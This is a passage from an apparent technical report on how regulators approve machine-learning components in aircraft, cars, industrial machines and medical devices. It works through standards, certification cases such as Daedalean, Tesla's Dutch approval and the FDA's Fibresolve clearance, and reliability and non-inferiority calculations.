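A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log the hours needed for level C in one year and those needed for level B in a century. The agencies do not ask for proof by flight hours alone at any level, but the difference shows why they have stopped at level C. Up to that level, testing can still catch a bad assumption in the process evidence.

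Daedalean, a Zürich company, has come closest to an approval at level C. Its system uses cameras and a neural network to detect other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit no position, and warn the pilot. Daedalean sells it as PilotEye for aeroplanes, developed with the American manufacturer Avidyne, and as Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, with EASA validating at the same time.

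In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that the agencies had completed two of the four audits and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, repeated that aim in an interview at the Paris Airshow (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*). He also said that both agencies had given the company guidance on how to certify the system. The first two audits had taken three and a half years, so finishing the other two in six months was ambitious. In October, AOPA, the American association of private pilots, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

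Destinus, a European maker of military and civil flight technology, then bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reports that the civil work will continue alongside defence work. No approval has been announced since.

Others had also expected faster progress. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said that the agency's framework would make it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, on applications from several manufacturers and suppliers.

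Learned components have flown in tests and demonstrations. Daedalean took part in flight tests of a neural-network landing aid with the FAA, which published a 140-page report on them in 2022. Gouverneur told Scerri that a helicopter had flown a circuit of 70 nautical miles using only the terrain to find its position. Joby, which is developing an air taxi, uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and Evans reports that one of its aircraft stopped by itself for an object on the taxiway. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) records that the agency had already applied its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, but a special condition only sets out what an applicant must show and is not an approval.

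Jon Damush of uAvionix told Evans's panel that an earlier company had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a detection system. Because the company used these encounters for training, they don't establish an upper bound on the system's miss rate. The same number of independent tests without a miss would support an upper bound of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter.

There is no public record of a regulator refusing approval. This is weak evidence of success, because a company in difficulty can withdraw its application or delay the project.

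The situation is similar on the ground for anything that controllers would rely on. Waller's slides from late 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list conflict detection for air traffic control, traffic flow management, detection of runway debris and wildlife, aircraft inspection, and obstacle detection for delivery drones. The agency is studying these uses, and the slides record no approvals. Many AI tools already in use don't need approval, because people check their output or because the tools don't affect safety.

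### Cost and opacity

Manufacturers complain most about having to certify the same component twice under different approaches. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would pay for this, argue that the added cost would keep machine learning, and any safety benefit it brings, out of aircraft. They don't estimate the cost, and the only indication of its scale is that Collins spent more than a year working with a single agency on a modest altitude adviser.

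EASA responds to complaints about regulatory burden by saying that the effort required should be proportional to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. That helps a company with a low-risk product, but a company facing two sets of requirements still has to meet both. The better response is the joint pledge by EASA and the FAA to make full use of their safety agreement, which allows each agency to accept the other's findings. Daedalean's parallel certification is the most prominent test of that pledge, and it has not yet led to approval by either agency.

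The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It wants human operators to remain the sole decision-makers and AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It also fears that a system at the edge of its domain might stop answering, or invent an answer without telling the crew.

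EASA says users must understand a system's limits well enough to intervene, and its framework requires explanations, records for investigators and monitoring in service. EASA distinguishes the explanations engineers and auditors need, about why a model behaves as it does, from those pilots need, about whether to trust a particular output. For now, it also keeps learned components out of the most critical functions.

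This meets part of the objection, because records let investigators trace what a system received and what it advised, and a domain monitor can warn the crew when the system is outside its limits. But the association asks for processing that people can understand, and nobody can supply that for a network with millions of weights. EASA accepts that some opacity will remain, since its special condition lists the "residual risk" of the black box as something to mitigate. Taken literally, the pilots' criterion would exclude every large neural network, however well it performed in tests.

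Ford told Evans's panel that a pilot doesn't care whether a function uses a neural network or conventional software, only that it works and gives an alert when it fails. The pilots' association evidently disagrees, but the two sides could agree on the need for failure alerts. Reliable alerts would remove much of the danger of using an opaque network, but the monitors tested on runway images so far caught only about half of the errors.

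## Approval of road vehicles and industrial machines

Carmakers have for years sold cars with learned components in functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, while aviation agencies are still working through their first cases. The car industry divides safety work among three standards according to the cause of the harm.

| Standard | Cause of harm | Example for a pedestrian detector |
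|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in the electronics or software | A memory error changes one of the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance with nothing broken | The network misses a person under an umbrella at dusk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Weaknesses that come from machine learning | The training images contain no wheelchair users |

### One pedestrian detector, three standards

A self-driving car in a city might use a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, with lidar as a second source.

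Under ISO 26262, the team first rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, as Salako and Muhammad describe. Hitting a pedestrian in a city gets the top ratings for severity (S3) and exposure (E4), and with nobody at the wheel it also gets the worst rating for controllability (C3). Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Here the sum is 10, so the pedestrian detector's safety function is ASIL D. If a driver supervises the car and at least 90 per cent of drivers could prevent the collision, controllability improves to C2 and the same detector needs only ASIL C. That lower rating is wrong if drivers stop paying attention because the system usually works.

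For ASIL D, the target rate of random hardware failures that cause the hazard is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers meet it with error-correcting memory and duplicate processors, and they test the software against its requirements. This work gives them good reason to believe that the computer runs the network as its developers trained it.

ISO 21448 covers cases where a network runs correctly but fails to detect a person. The development team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, and measures how the car behaves in each. The team can then retrain the network, add a sensor or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. It must also search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of, mostly by driving and simulation.

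ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the network itself. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which developers derive the network's safety requirements, including the component's functional requirements, the definition of its input space, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. For the detector, a requirement might set the maximum miss rate for wheelchair users within 60 metres and the number of such users in the test set. Not every learned component needs all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, because the network uses no complex sensors.

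*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has yet turned the acceptable risk for a whole Level 3 car into error rates for its learned component, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes is already done. Level 3 cars drive themselves in limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary.

The missing step is the same conversion that Pai carried out for runway signs. Suppose that the company accepts one collision from a missed pedestrian in 100 million hours, that the car has to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, and that the lidar misses one pedestrian in 10,000. All three figures are invented. The camera and lidar together may then fail in 5 × 10⁻⁹ of encounters, and the network's allowance depends on how often one cause defeats both sensors:

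| Share of camera misses that also defeat the lidar | Permitted miss rate of the network | Encounters without a miss for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| 1 % | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million |
| 10 % | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million |

The three standards leave the engineer to find that share, which changes the requirement a thousandfold.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests another way to meet ISO 26262, using a runtime monitor as the independent safety mechanism the standard requires. For ASIL D, the standard's target is 99 per cent coverage of single faults in the hardware. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tried on runway images caught 48 per cent of the network's errors, so a developer would need a far better monitor to use this approach for a camera.

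### A safety case that the fleet keeps checking

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of a self-driving vehicle. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of the first edition, published in 2020. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment. It is voluntary and sets no acceptable accident rate. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes its role as the overarching safety case, with the other standards supplying parts of the evidence.

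Its most useful idea for engineers is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a safety case might claim that the network misses at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of pedestrians. The company can log every encounter in which the lidar finds a pedestrian and the camera doesn't. If a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20,000 encounters a day, the log should show at most about one such miss daily. If it shows ten a day for a week, the claim is false and the company has to revise its case, even if nobody has been hurt.

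Waiting for collisions would take much longer, because at the accepted rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour this fleet would have one in about 27 years. However, the indicator does not cover pedestrians whom both sensors missed, because the log has no record of them.

### Approval before sale or certification by the maker

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or component before the maker may sell it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 such type approvals a year. In the United States, the maker certifies that its vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls.

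The National Academies committee contrasts road vehicles with aviation, where the FAA is involved early in development, while NHTSA usually comes in near the end. The committee would like manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before wide use, so that regulators stop relying on investigations after accidents. No federal standard limits the miss rate of a car's learned pedestrian detector, so an American maker can sell a driver-assistance system without showing anyone its test results. European type approval requires the maker to show them to an authority, but the public may still not see them.

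### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted on two identical sets of rules because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) had asked the American public for comments on the draft.

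The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and member countries have six months from the formal notice to object (United Nations, 2026). If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force, probably in late January 2027. It does not cover driver assistance, in which a person supervises the car.

Under the new rules, an approval authority mainly examines the maker's safety management, its safety case, and its plan for monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. Session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs, confirm that the drafters relied on these more than on strict test methods with pass and fail limits. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules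 contain no single performance metric.

This suits learned components, since a fixed set of track tests would reveal little about a network that meets endless variations of each scene. It also means a great deal depends on the assessors, because under mutual recognition a car that one lenient authority approves can be sold in every other member country. The session reports record a British clarification that the regulation's competence requirements bind only authorities that grant approvals, so an authority that receives a car approved elsewhere doesn't have to be able to judge its safety case.

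### How safe is safe enough

Regulators use several criteria for the risk that they will accept:

| Criterion | Where it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful human driver | New UN rules | The car performs at least as well as such a driver |
| Equivalent safety | EU exemption for new technology | The car is at least as safe as existing rules require |
| Positive risk balance | Principle of a German ethics commission, 2017 | The car causes less harm overall than human drivers |
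| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Indicative figure in the EU rules for fully automated vehicles | The total death rate stays below the figure |

The EU rules in the last row already allow approval of fully automated vehicles, and a 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex adds requirements for automated valet parking.

Engineers need a definition of the careful driver before they can use the criterion. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, provides one. Its reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a car cutting in is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, this driver avoids a collision whenever the gap is at least 21 metres. The gap needed is 9 metres if the other car is 5 metres per second slower, and 36 metres if it is 15 metres per second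 slower. An automated car must avoid every collision that the reference driver would avoid.

That gives the designer a distance and a time. A perception system that required twelve images at ten per second, like the runway-sign detector, would need 1.2 seconds before it could act, slightly more than the reference driver's 1.15. It would have to brake harder or confirm the danger with fewer images.

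The new UN rules don't prescribe this model. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* has manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and doesn't presume that any one approach is better than the others. A British proposal of 31 May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, mentions approaches based on a reference driver and on behaviour. Two companies could therefore measure their cars against different careful drivers, which would make their results hard to compare.

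Koopman has long objected to criteria based on averages. The average human record includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it is a low standard. An average can also improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 60 people in cars and 40 on foot, and automated cars would kill 20 and 55 over the same period. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 75, but more pedestrians would die. SMIRK had a mild version of this problem, because its safety cage kept rejecting the construction worker.

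Koopman also points out that a human driver who runs a red light and hits someone has been negligent, and that courts do not excuse this because the driver had a spotless record. He and the law professor William Widen have proposed that an automated car should owe the same duty of care as a human driver, and that the manufacturer should be responsible for breaches.

The main argument for using averages is that more people die if regulators wait. In a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and Groves estimated that allowing cars only slightly safer than the average driver would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. This is a good argument about when to start, but it doesn't answer Koopman, since a regulator can require a better average and also set limits for pedestrians, children and red lights. Engineers need the separate limits anyway, because they can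 trace a limit for pedestrians to a detector but can't do the same with an overall limit.

### Tesla's end-to-end network in Europe

The most contested European approval is for Tesla's driver assistance system, which the company sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system uses a neural network that learns to imitate human driving from recordings. It steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but has to watch the road and is legally responsible.

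The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system for the Netherlands in April 2026, after a year and a half of testing. Because the system doesn't comply with UN Regulation 171, the rule for driver assistance, Tesla used an exemption for new technology under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. According to the Finnish agency Traficom, the applicant has to show that the system provides a level of safety at least equal to that of the existing requirements.

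Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of the evidence, gives as its first reason for the conflict that the network's driving is probabilistic and therefore incompatible with rule-based regulation. Tesla requested five exemptions. They let the car start manoeuvres itself without asking for hands on the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads. They also let it start a manoeuvre when the driver seems distracted, corner harder than the rule permits, and exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. A hand-written program that did these things would need the same exemptions, so the approval settles little about how to certify a learned component.

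RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence:

- more than 3,000 hours of testing by RDW on tracks and public roads, with over 1,000 test runs
- data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe
- a comparison with recent Teslas without the system, for which RDW's own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics

RDW also raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. By June nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define there. The death rate for American drivers in the RAND calculation implies about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so the record is no evidence about fatal crashes.

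Tesla reports much larger comparisons from North America, where it found 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions on ordinary roads with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation, which may all affect when drivers switch the system on. RDW also stresses that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

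The European sample is small. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision caused by the system, which supports an upper bound on the collision rate of about one per 260,000 miles. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, a summary of a Reuters investigation in The News International, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers said the European samples were too unequal to compare crash rates. Tesla had used substitutes for crash rates, such as hard braking, horn use and indicator use, and the researchers considered some of these poor measures of danger.

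Like Waymo's crash record, these figures describe a whole system, in this case the network and its supervisor. When the driver corrects a mistake, no collision appears in the data, so the figures are little evidence of how the same network would perform without a driver. Tesla itself says that judging the system only by how well it carries out manoeuvres mischaracterises it.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, objects that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* also cites two US federal investigations of the American version, one into running red lights and one into missing warnings to drivers. ETSC objects to the procedure as well. If the EU authorises the exemption, the European Commission has to propose matching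 changes to Regulation 171. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that a closed committee would in effect make policy for every carmaker.

National authorities have already obtained changes to Tesla's FSD. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved a cut from 50 to 10 per cent in how far drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit. Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring.

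The member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France, previously one of the main critics, will vote in favour. Nearly a dozen other countries have followed the Dutch approval, and a rejection would invalidate all of these approvals. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* cites the Danish road authority's estimate that the Dutch approval would lapse six months after a rejection.

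### Safety integrity levels for machines

Presses, robot cells and conveyor lines come under IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 evolved. It grades a safety function, such as stopping a press when somebody reaches into it, by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures of the function, and that limit depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Failures per demand, for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands | Failure-free test for 95 per cent confidence |
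|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻¹ | below 10⁻⁵ | 30 demands or 300,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻² | below 10⁻⁶ | 300 demands or 3 million hours |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻³ | below 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 demands or 30 million hours |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 demands or 300 million hours |

Machine builders also use performance levels from a to e, defined in ISO 13849, where level d corresponds roughly to SIL 2.

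The numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures. For systematic errors, the standard recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), and its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. It contains no method for functions trained on examples. The German research project safe.trAIn (2025), which studied driverless trains, concluded that no standard has a generally accepted method for showing that AI meets a SIL.

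ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts the problem without solving it. It classifies each use of AI by its influence on safety:

| Use | Role of the AI | Example at a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A camera network stops the robot when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide | A network checks whether the safety camera's lens is dirty |
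| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool drafts or reviews the controller's code |
| C | Outside the safety system but can affect it | A network plans the robot's path, and a conventional scanner stops the robot |
| D | No effect on safety | A network counts finished parts |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional measures, such as monitors or redundant channels, and for Class III no known set of measures is sufficient. A deep network that recognises people in images belongs in Class II at best. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, whereas a technical report only provides information.

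### A certified camera, and what the certificate covers

The clearest public claim to a SIL certificate for a learned safety function comes from Invanta, a maker of industrial safety sensors. Invanta announces in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor, which detects people near machinery and stops the machine, has been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. Invanta calls it the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate.

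The company doesn't say in its announcement which part the assessor examined or what safeguard exists if the network misses someone. This makes a large difference to a buyer, because a certificate for the camera's electronics and software would mean that the hardware rarely fails unnoticed. Only an assessment of the detection itself would establish a limit on how often the sensor misses a person.

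If the SIL 1 limit does cover missed people, the share of entries a machine may miss depends on how often people enter its zone. At a press where people enter ten times an hour, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows one miss in a million entries. Showing that would take three million entries in a row without a miss. In a closed cell that somebody enters once a year, the same limit allows one miss in ten entries.

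Most machine builders avoid certifying the learned part by putting it in use C. A warehouse robot may plan its route with a neural network while a conventional laser scanner, certified to performance level d, stops it when anything comes within a set distance. The certificate covers the scanner and the circuit that stops the robot, and the network needs no certificate. This lowers productivity, because the scanner stops the robot for pallets as well as people.

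A designer who wants the camera network itself to stop the machine can at least calculate the distance it needs. ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices, uses

S = K · T + C

where K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the time to detect the person and stop the machine, and C is an allowance for reaching past the sensor's field, up to 1.2 metres near the floor. If the machine stops in 0.5 seconds and the network needs three images at ten per second, S is 2.5 metres. A rule that needs twelve images would increase it to 3.9 metres, which many factory halls don't have room for.

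Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable person detection* applies the development process of ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO wrote for cars, to an industrial person detector. The institute says that technical and legislative challenges still keep AI out of safety-critical environments.

### EU law on machines and on AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but they must involve an independent body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines with such systems built in.

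The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A narrow reading would cover only models that keep learning in service, which hardly anyone proposes for a safety function. The Danish Technological Institute, which offers these assessments, uses a broader working definition in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, covering software that uses machine learning and works from generalisations derived from data. A frozen person detector fits that definition. The broad reading makes more sense, since a frozen network can also miss people, and a maker that relied on the narrow reading would risk having its product withdrawn.

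The answer also matters under the EU AI Act, which classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product on the Act's list and the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. High-risk systems are subject to the same duties that EASA's proposal for aviation responds to. For a person detector, these would include managing risks throughout the product's life, training and testing on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use, keeping automatic logs, and letting people oversee the system and intervene.

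The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including safety components. Lawmakers also discussed leaving machinery to its own regulation, so a machine builder has to check the amended text to see which law imposes the duties.

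As with aircraft, the Act does not impose its high-risk duties directly on cars. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle-approval laws, so carmakers have no fixed date in 2028 to prepare for.

The Act's most useful requirement for engineers is that the provider's instructions state the accuracy users can expect, the metric used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. These instructions resemble a data sheet, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a confidence level, so a supplier could probably comply without telling the machine builder how far from the press to mount the camera.

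## Approval of medical devices and nuclear systems, and control of later changes

Medicine has far more learned components on the market than aviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks it. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) notes that none of the devices uses generative AI.

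The FDA can authorise so many devices because, for most of them, it asks whether the new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Unlike the aviation agencies, it seldom asks for a probability of failure.

### Comparison with an existing device

The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker supplies its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a category and sets conditions for it. Most others use a 510(k) submission, in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. In an earlier version of the list, 1,195 of 1,247 devices had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

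The evidence for a diagnostic model usually comes from running it on stored cases with known diagnoses. The maker reports sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the model detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it that the model correctly classifies as negative. The maker can compare these figures with a fixed performance goal, another device or a group of doctors. In a non-inferiority test, the new device may do worse than the comparator by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

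Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, shows how this works. Its neural network reads a chest scan and reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". IPF, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a scarring lung disease that doctors find hard to tell from some 200 others. Imvaria set two goals, a specificity above 80 per cent and a sensitivity no worse than that of five experts who reviewed the same patients' records. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* gives the results:

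| Scans | Patients | Fibresolve: sensitivity | Fibresolve: specificity | Experts: sensitivity | Experts: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 41 % | 87 % | 13 % | 96 % |
| Slices of 3 mm or less, the approved use | 137 | 55 % | 82 % | 20 % | 95 % |
| Slices under 1.5 mm | 55 | 56 % | 68 % | 11 % | 92 % |

Fibresolve met both goals on the full set, but the FDA's reviewers called the choice of goals statistically unsound. The experts had followed strict criteria, so they flagged few patients and their sensitivity was easy to beat. The specificity goal was far below what the experts achieved. A program that flagged 14 per cent of patients at random would have beaten both goals, with a sensitivity of 14 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent.

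Performance was also weaker in the subgroups than overall. On the thinnest slices, specificity was below the goal, with a confidence interval from 50 to 82 per cent.

The FDA still granted the request, because it saw a "small probable benefit" in a disease that is hard to diagnose. In the approved use, Fibresolve found 22 of 40 patients with IPF and wrongly flagged 17 of the 97 others. A component that misses 45 per cent of its targets would be of little use in an aviation safety assessment, but the FDA relied on the people who use the device. The label limits Fibresolve to specialists who weigh its output with all the other findings, and forbids them to use it to rule the disease out. Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, the FDA also required a study on modern scans once the device was on sale.

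### What clearance leaves open

Results on stored scans do not show whether patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three of the devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

They also don't show how a model performs in another hospital. The records company Epic supplied a sepsis alarm to US hospitals without FDA clearance. Epic had reported that its model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it in 76 to 83 per cent of pairs. When Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021, the figure was 63 per cent, and the alarm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

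Recalls are a rough indicator of problems with cleared devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

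*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the link between missing clinical studies and recalls look less certain. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But the recall rate was also higher for products that combine software with hardware, at 12.1 per cent, than for software alone, at 2.1 per cent. After adjustment for such differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

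Recalls are also a poor substitute for a failure rate, because somebody has to notice a fault first. A doctor who learns a year later that a scan showed fibrosis may never trace the delay to the software.

### The predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that retrains its model normally needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

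Imvaria added such a plan to Fibresolve, and FDA (2025) cleared it on 7 November. The plan has the three parts that the guidance asks for:

| Part | What the guidance asks for | Fibresolve's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific, testable changes, whether software or people carry them out, and how often | A new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age while keeping the scan |
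| Modification protocol | Rules for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass criteria fixed in advance | The statistical tests from the original authorisation, with performance at least non-inferior |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Better performance and generalisability, against the risk of losing either |

In practice the maker proceeds as follows:

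1. It checks that the change is on the list.
2. It collects data and retrains as the protocol prescribes, keeping the test data away from the developers.
3. It tests the new version against the pass criteria. If the version fails and the cause lies in the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
4. It updates the label, tells users what has changed, and monitors the device in use.

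Changes that the plan doesn't cover follow the ordinary rules. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points to a flowchart in the guidance for deciding whether a change needs a new submission. The FDA also gives hypothetical examples. The maker of a patient monitor may retrain it to give fewer false alarms if the plan covers that, but if the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that ability. A skin-lesion program may be extended under its plan to new smartphones that meet the planned camera specification, but not to a thermal camera or to use by patients at home. Even a listed change needs a new submission if the maker departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different method to establish the true diagnosis.

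### One non-inferiority calculation

Imvaria has since used the plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include the company's chief executive, describe a second version that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. When the lung measurement is missing, the device falls back on version 1. The researchers compared the two versions on the original 300 patients, with a permitted loss of 10 percentage points in sensitivity and in specificity.

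Of the 83 patients with IPF, version 1 found 34 and version 2 found 37. The published agreement between the versions and their confidence intervals imply that version 2 found four patients whom version 1 had missed, and missed one whom version 1 had found. With g patients gained, l lost and n in total, the difference in sensitivity and its standard error are

D = (g − l)/n and SE = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

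which gives 3.6 and 2.7 percentage points. The lower 95 per cent confidence limit is D − 1.645 · SE, or −0.8 points. This is above −10, so version 2 is non-inferior. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reached the same verdict by resampling the patients.

The margin is generous, as some other possible results show:

| Gained | Lost | Sensitivity of the update | Lower limit of the difference | Verdict |
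|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 44.6 % | −0.8 points | Non-inferior |
| 1 | 4 | 37.3 % | −8.0 points | Non-inferior |
| 1 | 6 | 34.9 % | −11.2 points | Fails |

The second row is the mirror image of the actual result. An update that found three fewer patients would also have passed.

Sensitivity could keep falling over several such updates, even if each one passed. Three updates that each lost 3.6 points would reduce it from 41 to 30 per cent. The FDA's guidance therefore calls for comparing each update with the original device as well as with the latest version. In this example, the second update would probably fail the comparison with the original.

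Passing the test also provides no new evidence about performance on today's patients, because the test reused the scans from 2005 to 2018 that had worried the FDA's reviewers. The guidance calls for makers to explain how they will supplement or replace old data. The result supports the claim that version 2 is about as good as version 1 on those earlier patients, but the absolute figures are as uncertain as before.

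### Retrained models in other sectors

| Sector | What the maker may do with a retrained model |
|---|---|
| Aviation | Nothing in service until the change has gone through the design-change process, because the approval covers one frozen version |
| Cars, Europe | Send an update over the air if it leaves the approved properties alone, otherwise ask the approval authority first |
| Cars, United States | Send it without asking, and answer for defects afterwards |
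| Medical devices, United States | Release it if the plan covers it |
| Medical devices, European Union | Release it if the change is minor, otherwise undergo a new assessment |
| Nuclear plants, United States | Let the plant operator adopt it if a set of written tests shows no significant effect on safety |

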